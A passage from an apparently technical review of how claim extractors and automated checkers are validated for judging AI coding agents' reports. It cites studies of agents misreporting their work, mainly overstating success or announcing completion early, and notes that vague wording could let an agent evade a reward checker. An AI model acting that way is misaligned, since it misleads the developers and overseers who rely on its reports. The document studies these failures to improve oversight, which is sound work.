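Claimify has the best overall coverage score, with a macro-F1 of 83.7% against 62.5% for VeriScore, the runner-up. Its advantage over SAFE and DnD comes almost entirely from leaving out opinions and generalities. DnD drops fewer verifiable elements than Claimify, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text, or seven or eight such claims per answer. Almost all of VeriScore's claims follow from the text, but it drops 44% of the verifiable elements. Someone checking agent reports would have good reason to reject VeriScore despite its entailment score, because a false claim that never reaches the checker doesn't lower the report's reward.

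The researchers reviewed the elements for 80 sentences and found them satisfactory for 76. They then checked 806 coverage labels and disagreed with 25, or 3%. In 24 of those 25, the model had wrongly labeled an element as covered. For example, one sentence said that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims were that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. The model combined them, but together they don't establish that music can stimulate the release of dopamine. The model could make the same mistake with "The agent ran some tests" and "The date module has tests", which don't establish that the agent ran the date module's tests.

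The coverage figures therefore favor the extractors, and the choice of sentences probably adds to this bias. Metropolitansky and Larson left out the sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous (3.2% of the total with GPT-4o), although any verifiable content in them was lost. They also kept only the 81% of sentences where the model's labels agreed with human annotators about whether the sentence contained anything verifiable. The human labels were also uncertain in places, with a Krippendorff's alpha between annotators of 0.72 overall and 0.86 where both felt confident.

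Claimify misses about 12% of verifiable elements, while the 2026 audits found recall of around 99%. The later extractors used newer models and worked on different texts, but the counting method probably matters too. A model that checks each element will detect small losses, such as a missing date, that a person comparing a paragraph with a list may overlook. The human audits also treated a claim with missing details as a separate kind of fault. Neither figure reliably predicts what share of claims a new extractor will drop from a new kind of text.

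#### Testing whether missing context matters

For decontextualization, a model rewrites each claim with as much context as the source allows. The system then searches for evidence and reaches a verdict twice, once for the original claim and once for the fuller version. The result is acceptable if nothing was missing in the first place, if neither version finds support, or if both find support and the evidence for the shorter claim also supports the fuller one. (It is also acceptable if only the shorter claim's search finds evidence, as long as that evidence supports both versions.)

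All four extractors did about equally well, with 78% to 81% of results acceptable. In another 7% to 10% of cases, there was support for both the short claim and the version with its context restored, but the short claim was matched to the wrong evidence. For example, the architect of immigration policy was confused with a designer of buildings. In the remaining 11% to 14%, restoring the context changed the verdict.

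The verdict changed for one claim in eight, despite an entailment score of 99%, but extraction errors don't explain all of these changes. A longer claim has more details that can fail the check. It also leads to a different web search, which might change the verdict even when the original claim had adequate context. The test should work better on agent reports, because the checker can compare both versions of a claim with the same fixed record.

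The scores also depend on the model behind the extractor. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o, VeriScore's share of entailed claims fell from 99.2% to 80.2% and Claimify's from 99.0% to 95.4%. An audit of a prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the prompt will perform on another, so anyone who changes the model should repeat the audit.

### Measuring against a human list: FEVERFact

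Metropolitansky and Larson compare extracted claims with the source text. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) also compares them with claims written by people. Its data set, FEVERFact, has 17,000 of these claims, drawn from 4,400 Wikipedia sentences. Annotators had written them years earlier for another project, whose researchers later lost the file linking each claim to its sentence. Ullrich and colleagues restored the links with an entailment model. In a check of 89 sentences, all the claims linked to a sentence fitted it in 94.4% of cases.

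FEVERFact comes with six measures, four of which look at one claim at a time:

- **Atomicity:** a model that detects relations between things finds no more than one in the claim.
- **Fluency:** a grammar-correction model can't improve it.
- **Decontextualization:** a model trained to add missing context leaves it unchanged.
- **Faithfulness:** a model called AlignScore rates how well the source supports it.

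The other two measures, focus and coverage, compare the extractor's whole list of claims with the human list. Focus, which corresponds to precision, is the share of the extracted information that also appears in the human claims. Coverage, which corresponds to recall, is the share of the information in the human claims that the extractor captured.

The decontextualization measure is stricter than Metropolitansky and Larson's because it counts any missing context as a fault, even when fact-checkers would reach the right verdict without it. They give the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. Only one court fits, so naming it wouldn't change the verdict.

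The human lists cause a bigger problem, because the original annotators had to write between two and five claims per sentence, however much the sentence contained. Ullrich and colleagues found that these claims included only about 67% of the words in the source sentences that name people, places and other entities. An extractor therefore gets a lower focus score for including correct information that the annotators skipped, and its coverage score doesn't fall if it leaves that information out.

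To validate the measures, Ullrich and colleagues had people grade a blinded sample of generated claims. The human grades ranked the extraction models in the same order as the hardest automatic measure. That helps in choosing an extractor, but reward design also requires knowing how often the chosen extractor is wrong. Two measures can give the same ranking of five extractors and very different error rates for each. Metropolitansky and Larson's label-by-label check is more informative here because it gives both the number of mistakes and their direction.

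### When an extractor improves the report

Extractors usually have to rewrite a claim to make it stand alone, and rewriting can change its meaning. Among the unfaithful claims that Metropolitansky and Larson inspected, the most common causes were outside knowledge and invalid inference. One answer mentioned the Curiosity rover, and the extractor wrote "NASA's Curiosity rover", which is true but not in the text. Another answer listed eight medical technologies and said under the seventh, digital health, that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable. The extractor applied this to all eight. GPT-4o, which judged whether the text entailed each claim, accepted both.

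Adding NASA to a claim about a Mars rover does little damage. In an agent report, however, a helpful correction can hide the very error that the checker should find. Suppose the agent had written a slightly different report:

> I added four tests (leap day, century year and end of month). The tests I ran pass. The fix should now be live on the staging server.

Suppose also that the record shows three new tests, a successful run of the date tests, two failures in the payments module, and an old version of the code on the staging server. An extractor might rewrite the report like this:

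| Report | Extracted claim | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "I added four tests", followed by three names | The agent added three tests. | The extractor repairs a false claim, which then passes. |
| "The tests I ran pass." | All tests pass. | The extractor strengthens a true claim, which then fails. |
| "The fix should now be live" | The fix is live on the staging server. | The extractor removes the hedge, and the claim fails as a flat statement. |

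The first error is the hardest to notice afterwards because the extracted claim is true and matches both the record and the three names in the report. Only someone who compares the claim with the original sentence will see that the agent miscounted.

One remedy is to forbid the extractor from rewriting claims. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tell their extractor to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradictory, so that the checker doesn't test "a silently corrected paraphrase". A copied claim would keep the words "four", "I ran" and "should" from the example. Copying also makes invented claims easy to catch, because a text search can show whether each claim appears in the report.

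Copying sentences word for word can strip claims of their context. If an extractor copies "It passes", the checker can't know what "it" is. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from their nouns as the main bottleneck in their pipeline, because these cause the checker to report contradictions that don't exist. Their prompt asks for standalone sentences "exactly as stated", but a sentence that begins with "It" can't be copied exactly and also stand alone. Copying also makes it harder to split a sentence such as "I updated the parser and its tests" into two complete claims.

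Oukelmoun and colleagues' extractor is also limited to ten claims per answer. The answers in Bouchard and colleagues' audit averaged 27 claims, so this limit alone would have dropped more than half of them. Oukelmoun and colleagues measured accuracy only for whole answers, and it is unclear how reliably their small models followed the instruction to copy.

A sensible compromise is to store the exact quotation next to each rewritten claim. Claimify partly does this by putting the words it infers in brackets, so a reader can tell them from the words in the text. Simple code could then flag any rewrite that changes a number or a file name, or adds or removes a word such as "all", "only" or "should". A person or a second model would need to check only the flagged claims.

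### How far the results carry over to agent reports

The audits above cover web answers, encyclopedia-style text and medical conclusions. Hu and colleagues say that RefChecker focuses on plain text and leaves code and tables for later work, but agent reports often contain both. Copying a file name or a test count is probably easy for a current model, so the high rates of faithful claims may well carry over to agent reports. The rates of dropped claims are less likely to carry over, because they depend on what counts as a claim.

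Metropolitansky and Larson's annotation guidelines exclude sentences about a model's inability to answer, speculation, and most general introductions and conclusions. This is reasonable for a web answer, where "I could not find any information" isn't a fact about the world. In an agent report, the same rules would exclude "I could not run the payments tests", "The plugin should start normally" and "All the requested changes are complete". These statements describe the scope and success of the work, and overstated completeness was the most common error among the user-challenged claims that Yang and colleagues studied. An extractor that followed the guidelines would drop them, and an audit based on the same guidelines would count that as correct.

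Ambiguity raises a similar difficulty. Discarding a sentence with two possible readings makes sense for a fact-checker who doesn't want to accuse anyone unfairly. But if an agent's reward depends on the checker, discarding such sentences lets the agent avoid checks by writing vaguely. It would be safer to label the sentence as ambiguous and pass it on.

Layout can also change the meaning of a claim. Agent reports often consist of headings and bullet points, and Claimify, as tested, is given only the five sentences before the one it is splitting. Each bullet point counts as at least one sentence. If a report listed eight items under the heading "Not tested", the extractor would process the last three without the heading, and might turn the item "payments module" into a claim that the agent tested that module. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge this weakness for long lists and expect that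 more context would help.

They also point out that Claimify may not detect a missing date, because a sentence such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase. The claim "The tests pass" also doesn't say when. An agent may run the same tests many times with different results, so a claim without a time or version can match the wrong run.

An average over all claims can hide poor performance on the false ones. Suppose 4% of the claims in a set of reports are false and an extractor drops 1% of all claims. If the dropped claims are a random selection, the extractor loses about 1% of the false claims, but if they are all false, it loses 25% of them. Its overall recall is 99% in both cases. Extractors could drop false claims more often than true ones, because false claims about agent work are often broad assurances, which extractors tend to treat as introductions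 or conclusions.

Researchers could test whether an extractor drops or distorts unfaithful claims without first listing every claim in a report. Yang and colleagues have marked the unfaithful claims in their set of 435 reports. Researchers could run an extractor on those reports and count how many of the marked claims appear on its list with their meaning intact. Annotators would only have to look for the marked claims, which is much easier than searching a report for anything the extractor missed.

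## Agreement studies: how often are the verdicts right?

Even with a perfect list of claims, a checker can pass a false claim or fail a true one. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people to judge the same claims against the same evidence. Everyone labels a fixed set of items, so Cohen's kappa works again. The two students in Fan and colleagues' study agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a claim was supported, but the claims they judged came with cited sources. Agreement can be much lower when the evidence needs interpretation.

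### How two annotators came to agree

In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that analyzes customer-service conversations for businesses. A user asks a question such as "Why did the customer choose the plan?", and the tool answers with one-sentence claims about individual conversations. The researchers started with 17 questions and 30 conversations for each, which gave 510 claims. Annotators decided whether the conversation supported each claim. The published data set uses synthetic conversations to protect customers.

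Without guidance, two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.28, because they had different ideas of what "factual" meant. Shin and colleagues then wrote a guideline called 3D, for "decompose, decouple, detach". Despite the name, it has four steps. For the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", an annotator would:

1. look for explicit mentions of the concrete things (the customer, the plan, the dentist);
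2. look for explicit or implied evidence for descriptive words, such as "specific";
3. look for implied evidence for words that interpret the customer's feelings or behavior, such as "chose";
4. check the relation separately, in this case whether the dentist was the reason for the choice.

A claim counted as factual only if it passed all four steps. The guideline raised kappa to 0.58.

The annotators then met several times to discuss their disagreements, most of which concerned feelings and causes. In one conversation, a customer was "concerned" that an insurance card hadn't arrived, and the claim described the customer as frustrated. Some annotators accepted the claim and others didn't. Shin and colleagues removed 31 ambiguous claims about feelings and 53 about relations, and kappa on the remaining claims was 0.82.

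That last increase is weak evidence of how well two new annotators would agree, because removing disputed claims raises agreement almost by definition. The removal also left about one claim in six without a correct answer. The final data set has 410 claims, 65 of them non-factual.

Shin and colleagues tested 17 language models as checkers, running each of the general-purpose models ten times with each of four prompts. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with an F1 of 0.86 for detecting non-factual claims, when given the 3D guideline and told to write out its reasoning. Without the guideline, o1 scored 0.80. The guideline also raised GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.82 to 0.76, perhaps because the researchers had adapted the prompt only to o1.

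All these scores cover only the claims that people could agree on. A checker that supplies a training reward also has to return a verdict on the other claims, and nobody can say what its error rate is on those.

### Misreading the evidence or following a different rule

Two people can read the same log correctly and still disagree about the lock-file claim from the 29 February example if only one of them takes a successful installation as proof that the file exists. If the annotators accept this as proof and the checker doesn't, a study will count every such case as a false fail, even though the checker followed its instructions.

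Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how large this effect can be. They collected 900 answers from three small language models to questions with short reference answers. One person labeled all the answers, accepting extra details not in the reference as long as they were true. A second person labeled 300 of them, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81.

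Seven language models then judged the same answers under two different rules. The strict rule rejected anything the reference didn't support. The lenient rule matched the human instructions and rejected only contradictions and false details. Adding up the published counts for two of the models gives these error rates (the kappas are the lowest and highest across the three sets of answers):

| Checker | Rule | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Kappa |
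|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 76% | 1% | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Lenient | 15% | 12% | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 17% | 11% | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lenient | 11% | 14% | 0.71 to 0.76 |

Most of the apparent errors that make GPT-5.4 look almost useless under the strict rule disappear when it is given the same rule as the annotators. The two prompts also differed in length and structure, so Valjakka and colleagues ran a control experiment with GPT-5-mini that varied the rule and the structure separately, and found that the rule accounted for the improvement.

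Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, so it apparently applied even the strict prompt leniently. Different models can apply the same wording differently. GPT-5.4's kappa improved, but its false passes rose from 4 to 47 out of 401 wrong answers. Someone who mainly wants to catch false claims might prefer the checker with the lower kappa.

For agent reports, annotators and checkers need a shared rule about what can be proved from the log. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for a benchmark of unwanted actions by coding agents. Its annotators judge only what the log shows and assume nothing else. The prompts for the automatic checkers add details, such as that searching a file's text can count as reading the file but listing its directory doesn't. The lock-file claim would fail under a rule this strict but pass under one that accepts the normal effects of a successful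 command. Either rule could be reasonable, but researchers should choose one before labeling starts.

### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Fact-verification benchmarks contain human labels that later studies usually treat as correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 of these benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

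Four language models judged every example. When a model contradicted the human label, automatic judges checked whether its reasoning was complete and coherent. This left 344 examples, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 159 examples were ambiguous, and the model had made a mistake in only 68. The reviewers initially agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time.

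Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine checkers again. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth. Three larger models moved up one place each, and the other five, including the top-ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept their places. The scores changed more than the ranking. For example, o1's macro-F1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The original labels were therefore good enough for choosing the best checker but badly misleading about its error rate.

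The new labels are biased toward language models' verdicts. The researchers could find a wrong label only if at least one language model disagreed with it, and every correction moved the label toward a model's verdict. This tends to raise the scores of similar models. The researchers left the four screening models out of the ranking, but that removes only part of the problem if other models make the same mistakes. They also warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced their sample.

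Other studies may have the same problem with labels. *Verify with Caution* (2025), which examines the weaknesses of automatic checkers, explicitly assumes that the labels in the LLM-AggreFact collection are accurate and largely unambiguous. Eleven of the 14 benchmarks that Seo and colleagues re-examined come from that collection.

### When unfaithful claims are rare

Most claims in an agent's report are probably true, which makes both raw agreement and kappa hard to interpret. Suppose a person and a checker each judge 100 claims and agree on 95. Of the other five, the person calls three unfaithful and the checker calls two unfaithful. Kappa depends on what the 95 agreed verdicts were:

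| Both say unfaithful | Both say faithful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Unfaithful claims the checker passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95% | −0.02 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 94 | 95% | 0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| 47 | 48 | 95% | 0.90 | 3 of 50 |

In the first row, the person marks 3% of the claims as unfaithful and the checker marks 2%. They would therefore agree by chance on 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951 of the claims, slightly more than the 95% observed. This puts kappa just below zero, which reflects the checker's failure to catch any unfaithful claims, whereas the raw agreement hides it. But the sample had only three unfaithful claims, and adding one more that both marked would have raised kappa to 0.26. A kappa near zero could come from a useless checker or from a sample with too few unfaithful claims to test it.

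Do and colleagues' validation shows how difficult it can be to tell which. Three people labeled 200 agent logs on four questions, with the majority deciding, and three language models answered the same questions. Each cell gives raw agreement with the human label, followed by kappa:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
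| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Did it leave its environment intact? | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Did it avoid wasting resources? | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the values below zero mainly to the rarity of violations, which is plausible for the last two questions. The figures imply that people found at most three violations of each kind in the 200 logs. Gemini flagged at least ten logs on each question, none of which people had marked. Although its raw agreement with people was above 90%, it therefore reported violations at least three times as often as they did.

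Rare labels don't explain the low kappas in the first two rows. On file reading, Gemini reached a kappa of 0.85 with the same logs and human labels that gave Claude 0.08. On instruction following, Claude's expected chance agreement works out to about 72%, well below the level where a rare label dominates, and its actual agreement was even lower. Do and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to keep track of everything an agent did in a long log. That is worrying for agent reports, because checking a claim such as "All the requested changes are complete" requires the same kind of judgment.

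#### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

Some researchers add a version of kappa that assumes both labels are equally common. With two labels, it is simply

prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × raw agreement − 1

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a chatbot that helped people think about their careers. The chatbot was instructed to challenge users gently. Two people read 100 of its messages and marked those that contained a challenge. Kappa for their agreement was 0.34, but prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.86.

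Nepal and colleagues correctly attribute the gap to the rarity of challenges, since kappa gives little credit for agreeing that something rare is absent. But the two figures also imply that the coders agreed on 93 messages and that both saw a challenge in only about two of these. Only one coder saw a challenge in seven others. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects agreement on messages that obviously contained no challenge.

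Prevalence-adjusted kappa contains no information beyond raw agreement. It would be 0.90 in every row of the 100-claim example, including the one where the checker catches nothing. The F1 score for the rare label is more useful, and is about 0.36 for the chatbot's challenges.

The audit then used language models to label all 17,930 messages in the study. Nepal and colleagues validated the models only on messages where both people had agreed, which made up 86% to 96% of the sample, depending on the label. As in FECT, this left out the cases that people found hardest. On challenges, the chosen model reached a kappa of 0.85 against those agreed labels, far above the 0.34 between the two people.

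### Samples enriched with rare cases

If only one claim in 20 is unfaithful, a random sample of 100 will contain about five unfaithful claims. Researchers therefore often add more of them. This gives a better estimate of the false-pass rate, but it also changes kappa. Consider a checker that passes 20% of unfaithful claims and fails 5% of faithful ones:

| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
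|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.22 |

Although the checker is equally good in every row, a study with a balanced sample would report a kappa of 0.75, while a user whose reports contain 1% unfaithful claims would find 0.22.

Enrichment can also lower kappa. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied posts on Moltbook, a social network used mainly by AI agents. One language model flagged 5.7% of the posts as making strong claims about AI agents as a group. To test its labels, the researchers gave a second model 50 posts that the first had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. The second model confirmed 19 of the flagged posts and flagged none of the others, three of which it skipped. Agreement was 68% and kappa was 0.37.

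Cha and Kim point out that their kappas don't describe the whole collection of posts. Applying the same rates to ordinary data, where 5.7% of posts have a flag, gives 96% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. The second model flagged none of the 47 posts that the first left unflagged, but a sample that small doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%, which would lower kappa to about 0.30. Both coders were language models, so the study doesn't show how well either would agree with a person.

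False-pass and false-fail rates generalize to ordinary data better than kappa does if the cases added to the test set resemble natural ones. A checker that catches obvious lies planted for a test may still pass the vague assurances that agents actually write.

### Why more checkers help less than expected

Letting several checkers vote can make verdicts more reliable, but only if the checkers make different mistakes. If three checkers each pass 20% of unfaithful claims, a majority vote passes only about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but still passes 20% when they always make the same mistakes.

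Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine language models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled every pair, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct.

Each model then had a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one for every mistake. The average correlation between two models' lists was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

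effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On three further data sets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although someone without the correct answers wouldn't know which model to choose. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

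Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the correlation. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about the rule. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and models that all apply "contradiction" more broadly than most people do would appear to make the same mistake. But this can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

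Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, since the best method depends on whether most models share an error or only a few do.

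These correlations also make the corrected labels in *Verifying the Verifiers* less certain, since excluding the four screening models doesn't exclude others that make similar errors. For agent reports, a different kind of check may give a better second opinion. A short program that looks for the lock file on disk can make mistakes, but it is unlikely to make the same ones as a language model reading the log.

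### What a validation should report

No single statistic is enough. Valjakka and colleagues set a good example by publishing kappa, the number of errors in each direction, and the difference between how often the checker and the annotators flagged answers. Readers can use these to calculate the false-pass and false-fail rates.

A validation for agent reports should also state the rule for evidence and show how well people agreed before any discussion. It might look like this, with invented numbers for 500 claims drawn at random:

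| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two people working separately | 480 of 500 (96%), kappa 0.78 |
| Labels after discussion | 43 unfaithful, 445 faithful, 12 unresolved |
| False passes | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| False fails | 18 of 445 (4%) |
| Claims flagged, excluding unresolved ones | Checker 52, people 43 |
| Agreement between the checker and the final labels | 461 of 488 (94%), kappa 0.69 |
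| Checker's verdicts on unresolved claims | 8 passed, 4 failed |

Separate false-pass rates for different kinds of claims would also be useful, because a checker may be reliable on claims about file names and test counts but unreliable on claims that the whole task is finished.

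## Studies of reports written by real agents

Most of the error rates so far come from web answers, medical conclusions and benchmark questions. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published error rates for reports that coding agents had written for developers doing their own work. The researchers had to rely mainly on logs to decide what was true. Other researchers have used tasks where a program can inspect the final state of the system, but a report on a failed task can still be accurate.

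### Where the reports come from

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects real coding sessions from public GitHub repositories. Developers take part by installing a logging tool that saves their messages, the agent's replies, and the agent's commands with their outputs. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Code, from more than 700 repositories. These developers are early adopters who work in public, so private company projects are missing. Abandoned sessions may be missing too, because the tool attaches each log to a commit.

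In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined an early release of SWE-chat with another set of shared chat logs, for 20,574 sessions in total. They looked for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

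About 4,900 of the discarded candidates, more than a third, were accusations that the agent had not done something it might have done outside the log. A checker that treats a missing command as proof of inaction will wrongly reject true claims in the same way.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of their objections. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favor working code and announcements of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. However, because objections became rarer, the growing share doesn't mean that agents misreported more often. The trend is also not statistically significant when code editors and command-line tools are analyzed separately, although it points upward in both. Misreporting accounts for 26.66% of objections in command-line sessions and 20.36% in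 editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly late in the period, so the change in tools may explain part of the rise.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these misreporting episodes. They kept the ones in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which gave 395 claims. The records were too incomplete to settle 56 of them. The other 339 fell into eleven types of error in four groups:

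| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every result. The search page still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one component for silent audio, though no test had isolated it. |
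| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

Some claims belong to more than one group. Kappa between the two authors who assigned the types averaged 0.757 and ranged from 0.655 to 0.934 across the eleven types.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent, asked to repair missing database tables, added calls to a setup routine and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every instruction it received because each one began with a comment. A checker that tests only for signs of work would have passed the claim.

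Judging other cases requires knowledge of a particular tool. An agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only its summary line, which showed 236 files checked and "No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean," but a later run found a formatting error. Biome can print that summary even when it has found errors, so someone who didn't know this could read the log carefully and still accept the claim.

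The percentages describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims, because a broken feature is easy to notice, while a wrong explanation of why something broke may never cause trouble. Resolving the noticed errors took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time (medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes).

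### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, excluding those they had used in development, and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that weren't about completed work or were too unclear to classify, 435 remained. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

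The annotators marked a claim as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the records establish, so some of the claims they marked may have been true. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

The second author verified the first author's labels instead of labeling from scratch, so the 37% was not checked against an independent second set of labels. A stricter or more lenient pair of annotators could have arrived at a noticeably different figure.

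Other limits probably make the figure too low. Claims that the annotators couldn't resolve or never extracted can't count as unfaithful, but the reports that contain them are still among the 435. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the percentage as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

### How well FaithDetector finds them

FaithDetector, the automatic checker in this study, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the log up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. Its instructions, based on the eleven types of error, tell it to list the checkable claims, compare them with the log, and return a verdict on each with evidence and reasons. The baseline uses the same model and materials but a single request, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

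The comparison covers 2,356 annotated claims from 409 reports. The last seven rows below are calculated from the published percentages and the total number of claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on faithful claims | 96.67% | 90.20% |
| Recall on faithful claims | 97.76% | 95.83% |
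| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims not flagged | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Faithful claims not flagged | 1,830 | 1,794 |
| False-pass rate | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| False-fail rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Youden index | 0.85 | 0.56 |

FaithDetector therefore missed about one unfaithful claim in eight and wrongly flagged about one faithful claim in 45. The baseline missed two unfaithful claims in five.

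In one example, a report described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the baseline found no clear problem in that part of the report.

The real lock-file claim mentioned earlier went the other way. FaithDetector rejected it, while the baseline, like the annotators, accepted it.

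The comparison can't show how much the list of error types helped. FaithDetector's developers also wrote the annotation rules, which defined "unfaithful", while the baseline worked without that definition. Some of its 195 misses may come from applying a different definition. Similarly, some apparent errors disappeared when Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the annotators' rule.

Most of the unfaithful claims also come from just 57 reports. The sample contained 484 unfaithful claims, and reports with one or two account for at most 148 of them (62 + 2 × 43). The other 336 or more come from the 57 reports with three or more, which averaged about six each. The 13% false-pass rate therefore mostly reflects how FaithDetector handles reports with several unfaithful claims. Its rate for a single false claim in an otherwise accurate report, like the staging claim in the 29 February example, could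 be quite different.

### What the test counts as an error

Yang and colleagues scored only alarms about annotated claims, so a claim without an alarm counted as passed. The 63 missed claims may therefore include some that FaithDetector never listed and others that it listed but wrongly accepted. The 13% is a combined error rate for extraction and checking, which is useful for judging the whole pipeline but not for deciding which component to improve. For example, if FaithDetector never listed 30 of the 63, the checker's own false-pass rate would be 33 out of 454, or 7.3%.

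The same rule counts a dropped true claim as a correct result. A detector that listed only suspicious claims would therefore get the same score as one that also listed and accepted every true claim, but the two could produce very different rewards if the reward depends on the share of listed claims that pass. FaithDetector already returns explicit "Faithful" verdicts, so the researchers could separate the two kinds of miss by counting how many of the 63 claims received one.

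The alarms that this scoring leaves out could be about invented claims or about real errors that the annotators overlooked. If it left out 50 false alarms, counting them would lower FaithDetector's precision on unfaithful claims from 91% to 82% (421 out of 513).

The evaluation also leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, which are probably harder than the others. Yang and colleagues add that their annotations and their matching of alarms to claims may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

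### Using the final state as the answer key

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes bookings, issues refunds or fixes phone problems. At the end of each run, a program compares the state of the simulated system with what the task required, which can settle some questions that can't be answered from the log alone. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs had failed.

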